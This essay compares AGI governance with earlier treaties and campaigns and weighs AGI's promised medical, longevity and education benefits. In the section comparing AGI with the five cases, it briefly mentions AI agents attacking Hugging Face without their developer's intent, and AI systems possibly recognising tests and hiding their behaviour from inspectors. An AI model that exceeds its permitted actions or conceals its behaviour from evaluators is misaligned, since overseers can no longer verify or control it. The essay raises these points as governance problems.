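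Complexity is only one source of difficulty. The IAEA has an easier technical task than an AGI agency would, but it needs nearly every government to cooperate. Neither version of the panel's comparison covers the hardest part of the nuclear problem, which is persuading nuclear-armed states to give up their weapons. They have not done so in 81 years. An agreement that made the United States and China give up a lead in AI would be much more like disarmament than like inspecting Canadian reactors.

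### Two weapons bans, one with inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and SIPRI counts 190 parties. The convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the convention, joined it, and then greatly expanded its secret weapons programme. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Other governments were suspicious but could not send anyone to check, and the argument lasted until the 1990s, when Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak.

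Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in talks that began in 1995. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of its biotechnology companies and defence laboratories. The parties are still trying. According to SIPRI, a working group began drafting concrete text in 2025, but procedural deadlock kept it from adopting a final report.

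The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997, has 193 parties and a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members declare their weapons and relevant factories, and inspectors visit the factories and watch the weapons being destroyed. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection of a suspicious site, though none ever has. By 2023, the OPCW had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes.

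Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, declared a weapons programme, and appeared to have eliminated it by 2016. OPCW investigators later proved that it had used chemical weapons several times since 2014. Other members tried for a decade to bring it into compliance and failed. In 2025, a new Syrian government promised full cooperation. Inspections let investigators establish what Syria had done, which nobody could do for the Soviet Union in 1979, but they did not stop the attacks.

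Inspections explain only part of the difference between the two conventions. A chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material and large plants, while a laboratory can grow a dangerous culture from a single vial using the same equipment that makes vaccines. Negotiators could include inspections in the chemical treaty partly because inspections were practical. Armies also had less to lose by giving up chemical and biological weapons, which Dasdan describes as unreliable, hard to control and often less effective than conventional ones. Even so, a complete ban on chemical weapons was not signed until 78 years after their first large-scale use in 1915.

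AGI has something in common with both chemical and biological weapons. Large clusters of chips are bulky and easy to count, like chemical stockpiles, while a copied model is easy to hide, more like a culture in a vial. The chemical treaty also offers a way to protect companies' secrets during inspections. Manufacturers helped design the inspections, which let a site cover equipment or restrict access as long as it can show compliance another way.

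### Ozone: a treaty that rewarded joining

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments adopted a framework convention in Vienna in March 1985, two months before British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol followed in September 1987 and took effect in 1989. It now has 198 parties, including every UN member.

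The parties to the Montreal Protocol have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls. A 2022 scientific assessment for the UN projected that the ozone layer would return to its 1980 condition by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica. Of the other cases, only smallpox has a result this clear.

Substitutes made it much easier to phase out CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell their replacements. In 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs. Once the main producers had substitutes to sell, a ban that applied to all of them didn't threaten their business and could even help it.

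The protocol also made staying out expensive, because parties could not trade in the controlled substances with countries that hadn't joined. Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying out, but loses $1 million a year for each party it can no longer trade with. It comes out $20 million ahead if 30 countries have joined, and $30 million behind if 80 have. The trade rule therefore created an assurance game, in which each new member gave the remaining countries more reason to join.

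Poorer countries received extra time and money. The Multilateral Fund, set up in 1990, has paid them several billion dollars to replace equipment and convert factories. This addressed a reasonable complaint, since rich countries had caused most of the damage and their companies owned most of the substitutes.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol could tighten its rules quickly. The original protocol required only a 50% cut in the main CFCs. In 1990 the parties agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to 1996 for richer countries. If they can't reach consensus, they can change the schedule for a substance already on the list by a qualified majority, and the change binds every party without new ratification. Adding a new substance takes a formal amendment, which each state must ratify.

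The Montreal Protocol has had breaches, and scientists detected a large one without visiting any factory. In 2018, researchers reported that the amount of one banned gas, CFC-11, in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than expected. A year later, others traced much of the new emissions to eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions soon fell again.

Several of these measures would suit a treaty on AGI. The parties could sell advanced chips only to one another, use a fund to give poorer members computing power, and lower a limit on training compute each year without a new ratification. They could also copy the protocol's rule for entering into force, which required at least eleven states that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. If an AGI treaty used shares of the largest AI clusters instead of consumption, it could reach two-thirds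 without China but not without the United States, based on the UN scientific panel's figures. Only a threshold above 85% would require both countries.

The devices are less useful without a substitute, and Dasdan thinks AI has none. But narrow AI might be a substitute for AGI. If tools built for particular purposes could provide most of AGI's medical or economic benefits, a government would give up much less by agreeing to limit AGI. Frontier developers would still be harder to win over than DuPont was, because the most capable models are almost their entire business.

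### Climate: everyone joined, and each chose its own duties

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, adopted in 1992, commits nearly every state to preventing dangerous interference with the climate, but it left numerical targets for later. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrial countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012, but set no targets for China, India and other developing countries. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Canada withdrew when it was on course to miss its target. The countries that stayed met their obligations, some of them by buying emission credits, while world emissions rose.

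Nearly every country joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each one set its own climate target. Countries must submit a new target every five years and report on their progress, but they face no penalty for missing a target. The United States left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026.

This trade-off between membership and strictness is hard to avoid when nobody can force a state to take part. Suppose a country could spend $1 billion on an emissions cut that prevents $5 billion of damage worldwide. The cut is worth making for the world as a whole, but if the country would suffer only 2% of that damage, it gains $100 million for its $1 billion. A treaty that demanded the cut would give the country a reason to leave. The Paris Agreement kept such countries in by letting them decide how much to do.

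Climate agreements have had mixed results. The UN Environment Programme estimated greenhouse gas emissions in 2024 at 57.7 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, about 50% more than in 1990. In November 2025 it projected warming of 2.8°C this century under current policies, or 2.3 to 2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. Both projections exceed the Paris goal of well below 2°C, but they are lower than the 3 to 3.5°C projected when governments agreed to that goal. Cheaper substitutes for fossil fuels have helped here too, as the price of solar panels fell by roughly 90% during the 2010s.

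The ozone and climate agreements have the same legal form, a framework convention followed by protocols, which the UNCPGA panel recommends for AGI. For ozone, governments agreed on binding limits two and a half years after the convention and later tightened them. For climate, they took more than five years to agree on limits and another seven to bring them into force, then largely gave up on common limits. The shared legal form can't explain this difference. CFCs were a minor product with substitutes, while fossil fuels powered most of the world's economy.

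AGI seems closer to fossil fuels in this respect. If the General Assembly wants every country to sign, it could easily produce a convention that lets each government set its own AI safety target. Dasdan thinks countries would be even more tempted to break an AI agreement than a climate one, because a country that keeps to a climate agreement loses some competitiveness but can adapt, while one that falls behind in AI might never catch up.

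### Smallpox: rivals with the same interest

In 1958 the Soviet deputy health minister, Viktor Zhdanov, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate smallpox, and the WHO adopted the goal the following year. Progress was slow until the WHO began an intensified programme in 1967, when the disease was still endemic in 31 countries and infected 10 to 15 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977, and the WHO declared smallpox eradicated in May 1980. The intensified programme cost about $300 million.

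An American, Donald Henderson, ran the smallpox eradication campaign, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. Neither side had to give anything up. Both were already paying to vaccinate their own people against a disease that travellers could bring back, and eradication would let them stop.

Eradicating smallpox required every country to succeed, including those least able to. It worked because the virus was unusually easy to find and because other countries supplied the staff and money that poor countries lacked. Infected people developed a visible rash, no animal carried the virus, and one dose of a cheap vaccine usually gave protection for years. Teams could search for cases and vaccinate everyone nearby without covering whole populations. Polio has proved much harder to eradicate because most infected people have no symptoms. The campaign against it began in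 1988 and still isn't finished.

Countries with smallpox welcomed help because they wanted to be rid of the disease. In AGI governance, the weakest link would be a careless developer, which may be careless because it is trying to catch up. In that case, offering it free safety experts won't make it more careful as long as safety work still slows it down.

The eradication of smallpox also depended little on trust between governments. Ken Alibek, a former senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who moved to the United States in 1992, says that the Soviet Union produced smallpox as a weapon while it was donating vaccine. It cooperated on eradication, where it gained nothing from cheating, but broke the Biological Weapons Convention, where it saw a military advantage and nobody could inspect. This suggests that the gain from cheating and the chance of being caught matter more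 than how friendly the governments are.

### AGI beside the five cases

The entries in this table are judgements supported by facts about each case. "Time available" means how long governments had, or believed they had, to act before it was too late.

| Case | Parties needed | Gain from defecting | Visibility of defection | Time available | Agreement on facts | Reversibility of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
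| Nuclear weapons | Two to cut most warheads; nearly all states to stop the spread | High | Medium: plants and materials leave traces | Decades | High | A new nuclear state can disarm; a nuclear war can't be undone |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Nearly all states | Low to medium | Medium for chemical, low for biological | Decades | High | Usually local harm; an epidemic could be worldwide |
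| Ozone | A few large producers at first, then nearly all states | Low once substitutes existed | High | Decades | Medium in 1987, high soon after | Recovery takes decades |
| Climate | About 20 large emitters for most of the effect | Medium | High | Decades, now partly used up | High | Lasts for centuries but builds up gradually |
| Smallpox | Every country with the disease | None | High | No fixed deadline | High | Teams could contain an outbreak and try again |
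| AGI | A few for limits at the frontier; nearly all for a universal convention | Very high | Mixed: large clusters are visible, their use and copied models much less so | Two to five years on Glenn's estimate | Low | Possibly none |

The clearest difference between AGI and these earlier cases is speed. The ozone treaty, the fastest of the successes, came 13 years after the first scientific warning. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, AI time horizons would double more than 40 times in 13 years. The trend may not last nearly that long, but even if progress slowed considerably, governments would need to negotiate several times faster than in any of these cases.

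The facts about AGI are also more disputed than those in the other cases. Governments may not have to wait for certainty, since they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had established that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. But the first step was affordable, and they could revise it as the evidence improved. Governments that disagree about AGI might likewise accept a cheap measure now, such as registering chips, with an agreed procedure for adding stricter ones.

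Private ownership makes AGI harder to govern than nuclear weapons, which governments built and controlled themselves. When Kennedy and Khrushchev agreed to stop most nuclear tests, they didn't need any company's permission. But companies made the world's CFCs and chemicals, and the treaties covering them worked with those companies' support. Frontier AI developers differ from those companies because they have more of their business at stake and a larger knowledge advantage over regulators.

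None of the six measures fully captures an AI system's ability to act without being told to. A warhead stays where its owner puts it, so a government that wants to comply usually can. OpenAI did not intend to attack Hugging Face, but its agents did so anyway. An AGI treaty would therefore have to cover breaches that no party intended. The nearest precedent is the smallpox virus, which also spreads by itself and which escaped from a British laboratory in 1978, killing one woman. Unlike a virus, however, an AI system might be able to recognise a test and hide its behaviour from inspectors, which would be a new problem for verification.

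Governing AGI looks easier than earlier global agreements mainly because fewer parties have to agree, at least while training the most capable models remains expensive. An agreement between two governments would cover most of the world's frontier developers, whereas the smallpox campaign had to reach villages in dozens of countries.

### How much a ranking can prove

These problems are arguably too different to rank, since the order depends on how much weight each measure gets. Dasdan's index is just as sensitive to judgement. AGI's score falls from 3,981 to 1,585 if losing a race is judged to bring major but recoverable losses. The index also averages the grades, so no single extreme condition can dominate. That is sensible for many problems, but one extreme condition, such as a failure that nobody survives, might be enough to make a problem the worst.

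Hindsight also distorts the comparison, because smallpox and ozone depletion look more manageable now partly because the efforts to address them succeeded. The WHO's members approved the budget for the intensified smallpox programme by only two votes, and in 1963 a forecast of only nine nuclear-armed states would have seemed optimistic. Governing AGI may likewise look somewhat harder than it is because no one has done it yet.

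All five cases are problems on which states eventually reached an agreement. The comparison leaves out problems where they failed, such as preventing war between great powers, which people have tried to do for centuries. States renounced war in the Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, but were fighting the Second World War eleven years later. A comparison that excludes great-power war cannot show that AGI is the hardest problem humanity has "ever" faced.

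Despite these objections, AGI would be harder to govern than anything else in the table, however the measures are weighted, if the agreement is a universal convention limiting self-improving AGI and Glenn is right about the timing and the danger. Such a convention would need about as many parties as the other cases and would be at least as hard as each of them on the other five measures.

If the United States and China instead agree to limit a handful of developers, AGI is easier to govern than most of the other cases in the number of parties that must agree, but harder on most other measures. Someone who thinks climate policy failed mainly because it needed so many countries could reasonably consider climate change the harder problem, especially if self-improving AGI turned out to be twenty years away.

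Treaty makers can also change these measures, as they have before. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and fund reduced the gain from staying outside, and the IAEA's Additional Protocol made secret nuclear work easier to find. Governments could do both for AGI by controlling chip sales and inspecting data centres. They can gain time only by slowing the technology down, so a waiting period like Amodei's or a pause like Wood's would make every other part of an agreement easier to negotiate.

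## The promised benefits: medicine and longer life

Governments are unlikely to attempt an agreement this hard unless they expect a lot in return. The UNCPGA panel's list of benefits, which Glenn copied into his May 2026 slides, begins with personalised medicine, curing cancer and cell regeneration. The list has no dates or explanation of how AGI would achieve these things, so it will be hard to judge in ten years whether it was too optimistic.

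Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a forecast that is easier to check. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he predicted that AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He also suggested that life expectancy could double to 150 years, in a passage quoted in Tom's Guide's *Anthropic CEO says AI will help us live longer and cure disease*. At Davos in January 2025, he called a doubling within 5 to 10 years "not at all crazy", according to Lifeboat Foundation's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*.

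### How Amodei's forecast has fared

Amodei's 5 to 10 years begin when someone builds what he calls powerful AI, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thought this could happen as early as 2026. OpenAI declared in September 2026 that it was "now in the AGI era", according to Fox Business' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra with major advances in AI capabilities*. OpenAI has a commercial interest in saying so, but if that announcement marks the start, his 5 to 10 years would end between 2031 and 2036.

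Amodei estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool for measuring or altering living things, drives more than half of all progress in biology. One example is the gene-editing method CRISPR. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. Amodei concludes that someone clever enough could already make many such discoveries, and that powerful AI could raise the rate at least tenfold. If ten new tools as important as CRISPR appeared in a single year, that would be strong evidence for his view well before 2031.

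Present gains are much smaller. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyses 207,000 research sessions and estimates how much AI could speed up discovery. Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the gain with current technology is about twofold in computational fields. The highest estimate, 16-fold, is for the future. Laboratory work limits progress in biology and chemistry.

*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98% of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey expect AI to speed up discovery in their field. The study covers academics who had joined a ChatGPT plan for researchers, so it probably missed many sceptics. Reading and writing, which do not replace experiments, accounted for more than half of the average participant's scientific messages.

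### One drug from target to approval

A new drug often takes more than ten years and $2 billion to develop, according to Springer Nature Communities' *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*. Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a good case for studying where AI can shorten that process, because AI helped choose the drug's target and design the molecule. Rentosertib is intended to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis.

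The dates below come from AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) and Proffitt's *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (2026). Dates after September 2026 are Insilico's plans.

| Step | What happens | Rentosertib | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Researchers choose a protein that helps drive the disease | End of 2019 | Most of the search |
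| Candidate | Chemists design a molecule that acts on the protein and test it in cells and animals | 18 months to a candidate | The design, but not the animals' response |
| Phase 1 | A few people take the drug to check that it is safe | Finished about 30 months after the search for a target began | Little |
| Phase 2 | A small group of patients takes it at different doses | 12 weeks of treatment; results published in June 2025 | Little |
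| Phase 3 | A larger trial compares it with a placebo | September 2026 to December 2029 | Finding patients and analysing results, but not the 52 weeks of treatment |
| Approval | A regulator reviews the evidence | March to September 2030 | Preparing and checking documents |

Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, says the company can go from nothing to a drug candidate in 9 to 18 months, but that after this "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The industry average for that early stage is two and a half to four years, according to Springer Nature Communities' *AI Meets IPF*. Rentosertib took 18 months, so it was one to two and a half years ahead of the average. But if Insilico keeps to its plan, rentosertib will be approved almost eleven years after the company found the target, which is about the usual time.

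The clinical stages after Phase 1 will take roughly eight years, but patients will be treated for only about 15 months of that time. They took rentosertib for 12 weeks in Phase 2a and will take it for 52 weeks in Phase 3. Recruitment takes up much of the rest. Insilico expects to need 26 months to enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites, or one patient per site every four months. Twice as many sites recruiting at the same rate would save 13 months, about as much as the low estimate of the time Insilico saved in finding the drug candidate.

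Amodei blames much of the delay in trials on drugs that barely work. The number of patients needed in a trial falls with the square of the effect to be detected. If 320 patients are enough to detect a certain improvement in breathing, about 80 would be enough to detect one twice as large, and Insilico could recruit them in under seven months. But a smaller trial reveals less about rare harm. If half the patients take the drug and none of them develops a particular side effect, doctors can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 2% in a trial of 320 patients, but only that it is below about 7% in a trial of 80.

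He thinks trials of very effective drugs could take about a year, and points to the COVID vaccines, which he says regulators approved in nine months. But a vaccine trial during an epidemic produces results within weeks, because researchers only need to see who catches the disease. Rentosertib has to slow a disease that progresses over years, so even one year of treatment is a compromise.

### What the rentosertib trial found

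The Phase 2a trial took place in China, and patients continued their standard medicines, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Of the 71 patients, 17 took a placebo, and three groups of 18 took 30 milligrams of the drug once a day, 30 milligrams twice a day or 60 milligrams once a day. The researchers mainly wanted to test safety, but they also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can force out after a full breath.

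After 12 weeks, this capacity had risen by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group taking 60 milligrams once a day and fallen by an average of 20.3 in the placebo group. The groups were small, so the uncertainty is large. The 95% confidence intervals run from 10.9 to 185.9 millilitres for the 60-milligram group and from −116.1 to 75.6 for the placebo group. By a rough calculation from these figures, the difference between the groups is 119 millilitres, with an interval from about −10 to 250. The result is encouraging, but because that interval includes zero, the drug may have had no effect on breathing.

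The dose with the best result also had the most serious side effects. Seven of the 18 patients who received it had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. Liver damage and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment. The data on patients' quality of life were largely inconclusive.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the Phase 3 trial in July, and the first patient took a dose on 9 September. Even a clear success would show only that one drug works. According to AJMC, Zhavoronkov and his colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that drugs discovered with AI had generally failed in Phase 2 about as often as other drugs. If that continues, AI will supply more candidates without making each one more likely to work, and patients will benefit only if hospitals can run more trials.

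### More ideas than laboratories can test

AI companies have recently become much better at supplying drug candidates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, reports that general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, which usually requires specialised biology models. One experiment aimed to make small proteins that attach to a chosen target, as many drugs must. GPT-6.2 designed the proteins' shapes, and specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and picked which designs to test.

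Of 322 designs tested in the laboratory, 35 (10.9%) bound their targets, including at least one for each of the five targets. 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site, contrasts this with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised design model. The difference may not matter much in practice. If every design has the same chance of success, a laboratory needs to test 20 designs at GPT-6.2's rate to be 90% sure of finding at least one that binds, and 11 at RFdiffusion's.

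OpenAI's models did better when they redesigned the binding parts of antibodies and nanobodies (smaller relatives of antibodies) that already worked. About two-thirds of the antibody fragments and 70% of the nanobodies bound their targets. In Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, from August 2026, Claude's designs succeeded against 14 of 15 targets, and between 22% and 35% of individual designs bound. The two companies used different targets, so comparing their success rates doesn't show which model is better.

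To become a medicine, a protein that binds its target must also reach the right tissue, avoid provoking the immune system, and change the course of the disease. Researchers can find out whether it does these things only by testing it in animals and people.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI and putting most of that time back into research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Hall adds in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that for 44%, the main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. The survey recruited scientists through online panels, so it may overrepresent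 frequent AI users.

Checking the AI's work also takes time. Among scientists who saved time by using AI, 46% spent more than a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. Mathematicians can check a proof against formal rules, but biologists have to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. This helps explain why AI has changed mathematics faster than medicine.

The time experiments take limits how much AI can speed up research. Suppose experiments take half the time in a project and AI makes all the other work ten times faster. The project then takes 55% as long, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the other work took no time, the project would go only twice as fast. For the tenfold gain Amodei expects, AI would also have to shorten the experiments or make most of them unnecessary.

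Amodei imagines AI as a "virtual biologist" that designs experiments, gives instructions to robots or people, and runs many projects in parallel. He accepts that some experiments must follow others, so he expects a century of progress to take ten years rather than one. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual laboratories, told Hall that automated laboratories can so far mostly handle only some kinds of chemistry experiment, and that work with animals is much harder. The laboratories can also be extremely expensive. Amodei's forecast therefore depends on progress in robotics and simulation as well as on more intelligent models.

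### Cancer, personalised medicine and cell regeneration

Cancer is hundreds of diseases with different causes, so a single cure is unlikely. Even without AGI, the American death rate from cancer has fallen steadily, by about a third since 1991, because fewer people smoke, doctors find some cancers earlier, and treatments have improved. A century at that pace would reduce the rate by nearly three-quarters. Compressing that century into ten years with AI would be a great achievement, but many people would still die of cancer. AI also can't speed up the part of the decline that came from people giving up smoking.

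Personalised medicine already exists. Doctors choose some cancer drugs according to the mutations in a patient's tumour. In 2025, doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a rare metabolic disease using a gene-editing therapy made for him alone in about six months. AI could make such treatments cheaper to design. Proving that they work is harder, since nobody can run a trial with hundreds of patients for a drug meant for one.

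The evidence for cell regeneration is at an earlier stage. OpenAI and the company Retro Biosciences used a specialised model, GPT-4b micro, to redesign proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells. In laboratory dishes, the redesigned proteins raised markers of this change to more than 50 times the level achieved with the natural proteins, according to oskarpearson's *OpenAI and Retro Biosciences Develop AI Model*. They also improved DNA repair. Regrowing an organ inside a patient would be far harder, partly because cells that turn back into stem cells in the body can form tumours.

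### What it would take to live to 150

People often mix up three measures when they make claims about longer life. Life expectancy at birth is the average age newborns would reach if death rates at every age stayed as they are today. Lifespan is how long a person lives, and the longest on record is 122 years. Healthy life expectancy counts only years in good health, and the World Health Organization puts it about ten years below life expectancy worldwide. A treatment that keeps very ill people alive longer raises life expectancy but adds no healthy years.

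Curing cancer would raise life expectancy less than most people might think, because the risk of dying from other causes rises steeply with age. In rich countries, an adult's risk of dying doubles roughly every eight years. Suppose this pattern holds at every age and the risk is 5.5% a year at age 80, close to the American figure. A life table, which follows a group from birth and counts how many are alive at each age, then gives a life expectancy of 78.6 years. Cancer causes about one American death in five, so suppose that ending it would cut the risk of death by a fifth at every age. Life expectancy would then rise by about 2.6 years, to 81.2.

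| Age | Still alive, out of 1,000 born | Still alive if nobody died of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 894 | 915 |
| 70 | 766 | 808 |
| 80 | 530 | 602 |
| 90 | 221 | 299 |
| 100 | 28 | 57 |

If curing cancer lowered the risk of death by a fifth at every age, people would face the risk that those 2.6 years younger face now, and life expectancy would rise by 2.6 years to 81.2. Estimates based on actual cancer death rates at each age put the gain at about three years. The gain is small because someone saved from cancer at 78 still has a 78-year-old's heart and brain, and will probably die of something else before long.

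Slowing ageing would achieve much more. If, from age 40, the risk of death doubled every 16 years instead of every eight, life expectancy in this example would be about 103. It would reach Amodei's figure of 150 only if the risk stopped rising at age 60, so that people of 90 or 120 were no more likely to die within a year than people of 60 are today.

Amodei calls doubling the human lifespan "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century. Much of that increase came from saving infants and children, each of whom gained decades of life. Rich countries can't repeat that gain because so few people there now die young. In the example, preventing every death before age 50 would add only about two years to life expectancy.

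In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing at the University of Illinois Chicago, and three colleagues examined deaths from 1990 to 2019 in the United States, Hong Kong and the eight countries with the longest-lived populations. They found that, overall, life expectancy had risen more slowly since 1990 than before. They concluded that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, and that radical life extension this century is implausible unless medicine can markedly slow ageing.

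People who expect medicine to greatly extend human life can accept all of Olshansky's figures. Doctors had no proven treatment for ageing itself, so the death rates he studied reflect treatments for separate diseases and can't show what a treatment for ageing would do. Biologists have doubled the lifespan of worms by changing a single gene, and the drug rapamycin has extended the lives of mice. But it may be easier to extend the lives of short-lived animals than those of humans, who already live much longer than most mammals of their size.

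Zhavoronkov is among the optimists. He calls lung fibrosis a "gateway indication" and thinks rentosertib's target might play a part in more than 60 conditions, including ageing as a whole. He told Proffitt that Insilico needs to run more experiments to prove it. The Phase 3 trial will collect data on patients' proteins, which may suggest other uses for the drug.

Testing a drug against ageing would be slow. Suppose a drug lowers the risk of death by a fifth, the same benefit as ending cancer in the example. Researchers would have to follow about 5,000 people aged 70 for five years to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. Amodei recognises the problem and hopes for faster methods. One possibility is an "ageing clock", which estimates a person's biological age from chemical changes in their cells or blood. But before regulators could rely on a clock, researchers would have to show that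 people live longer when a drug slows their clocks, and that requires at least one long trial.

Life expectancy is calculated from current death rates, so it could jump to 150 within a decade if those rates collapsed. People would take longer to actually reach that age. If ageing stopped everywhere in 2036, someone who was 80 that year would not turn 150 until 2106.

### Which benefits need AGI or a world agreement

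Nearly all the evidence so far comes from AI that already exists, and much of it from specialised tools. Glenn's book gives diagnosing illness as an example of narrow AI. Codreanu and colleagues found that scientists use general language models mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised models for predictions in their own field. Narrow AI therefore looks like a partial substitute for AGI in medicine. A treaty that stopped the training of more capable models would not stop the rentosertib trial or prevent protein designers from using GPT-6.2.

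AGI could bring better drugs sooner, and it may be necessary for the most ambitious promises, such as stopping ageing or replacing most experiments with simulation. Nobody yet knows how to do either, and these promises have the least evidence behind them.

Calling UN coordination "critical to achieving the Benefits of AGI", as slides by The Millennium Project (2025) do, exaggerates its importance for drug discovery. Insilico found its target without a treaty, and one company or university can publish a new method that laboratories everywhere then use.

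Trials are easier with international help, because each additional country brings more hospitals and patients. Rentosertib's researchers wanted their next trial to include patients from around the world, partly to find out whether the Chinese result holds elsewhere. But drug companies already run trials in many countries at once. Since 1990, regulators and companies have written common standards for trials through what is now the International Council for Harmonisation, whose members include the American, European, Japanese and Chinese regulators. As with Barrett's example of international time, countries have little reason to cheat on these standards.

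Sharing data is more contentious. A cancer that one person in a million develops each year produces about 340 new cases in the United States and 8,000 worldwide, so researchers who can use only one country's records may never see enough patients to find a pattern. Personalised medicine makes this problem more common by dividing large diseases into many small ones. But governments increasingly treat health data as a security issue. Since April 2025, the United States has restricted transfers of large sets of Americans' genetic data to China. A deal between the United States and China on secure research access would help, and it wouldn't have to mention AGI.

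Each country decides for itself whether to approve a drug, except in the European Union, where a company can apply once for the whole bloc. If more regulators accepted one another's reviews, patients in small countries would get new drugs earlier. For a drug against ageing, regulators would also have to agree on what counts as success. Without a common measure, a company might have to run a separate five-year trial for each regulator.

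Coordination matters most for access to medicines. Amodei writes that people generally get to use new medicines once companies have developed them, but poor people may have to wait a long time. Doctors in rich countries began treating HIV with effective combinations of drugs in 1996, at more than $10,000 a year per patient. At the end of 2003, only about 100,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa were on treatment, though millions needed it. The number of people treated rose quickly after Indian manufacturers cut the price to under a dollar a day and donors paid for the drugs through the Global Fund and an American programme.

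Maria Ressa, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, fears something similar with AI. In a statement published by the UN, she argues that the forces driving AI forward are different from those that would deliver its benefits. A company that discovers a treatment for ageing could make a fortune by selling it only to rich people. Governments could prevent this by buying in bulk, paying for trials in return for low prices, or licensing other manufacturers. They could work through existing health agencies and funds, and start with drugs discovered by today's AI.

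## The promised benefits: education and climate

Slides by The Millennium Project (2026) quote the UNCPGA panel's list of benefits, which also includes "individualized learning systems" and "addressing climate change". In his book, Glenn goes further on climate and hopes for "turning around global warming". Much of the delay in medicine comes from experiments and trials, whereas many of the tools that schools and power grids need already exist but are slow to reach the people who would use them.

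### Bloom's two standard deviations

The hope of a personal tutor for every child owes much to the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom. In 1984 he reported that students with their own tutor scored, on average, two standard deviations higher than students in an ordinary class. A gain that large would lift a student from the middle of the class to above about 98% of it. Schools can't afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom challenged researchers to find a cheaper method that worked as well. Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, cited Bloom's result in 2023 when he presented his organisation's AI tutor.

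Later research found much smaller effects. Bloom relied on experiments by two of his doctoral students, which lasted about three weeks and tested children on the narrow topics they had just studied. The tutored children also took regular quizzes and corrected their mistakes before moving on, so tutoring was only part of the help they got. In 2020, Andre Nickow and colleagues combined 96 randomised trials of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to above about 64% of it. Large programmes have generally had smaller effects than small ones. An AI tutor as good as a typical human one would still help schools greatly, but its effect would be much smaller than the one Bloom reported.

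### What students learned with chatbots

*From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025) describes a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria. In June and July 2024, students aged about 15 practised English after school with Microsoft's Copilot, a free chatbot then running on GPT-4. The researchers invited first-year students at nine public secondary schools and chose participants by lottery from the 52% who were interested. *Generative AI Now Proven to Advance Learning Outcomes in Nigeria* (Vota, 2025) puts the number of students at 800.

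The programme offered twelve 90-minute sessions over six weeks. Students worked in pairs at one computer. A teacher gave them an opening prompt that told the chatbot to act as a tutor and not simply supply answers, then walked around the room to keep them on task.

After the six weeks of sessions, students who had won a place scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those who had not. Their advantage on the whole test was 0.31, but that test also included questions about AI and digital skills, which the other students had had less chance to learn. Their advantage on the schools' ordinary end-of-year English exam was 0.21, which is the most convincing result because that exam covered far more than the sessions did.

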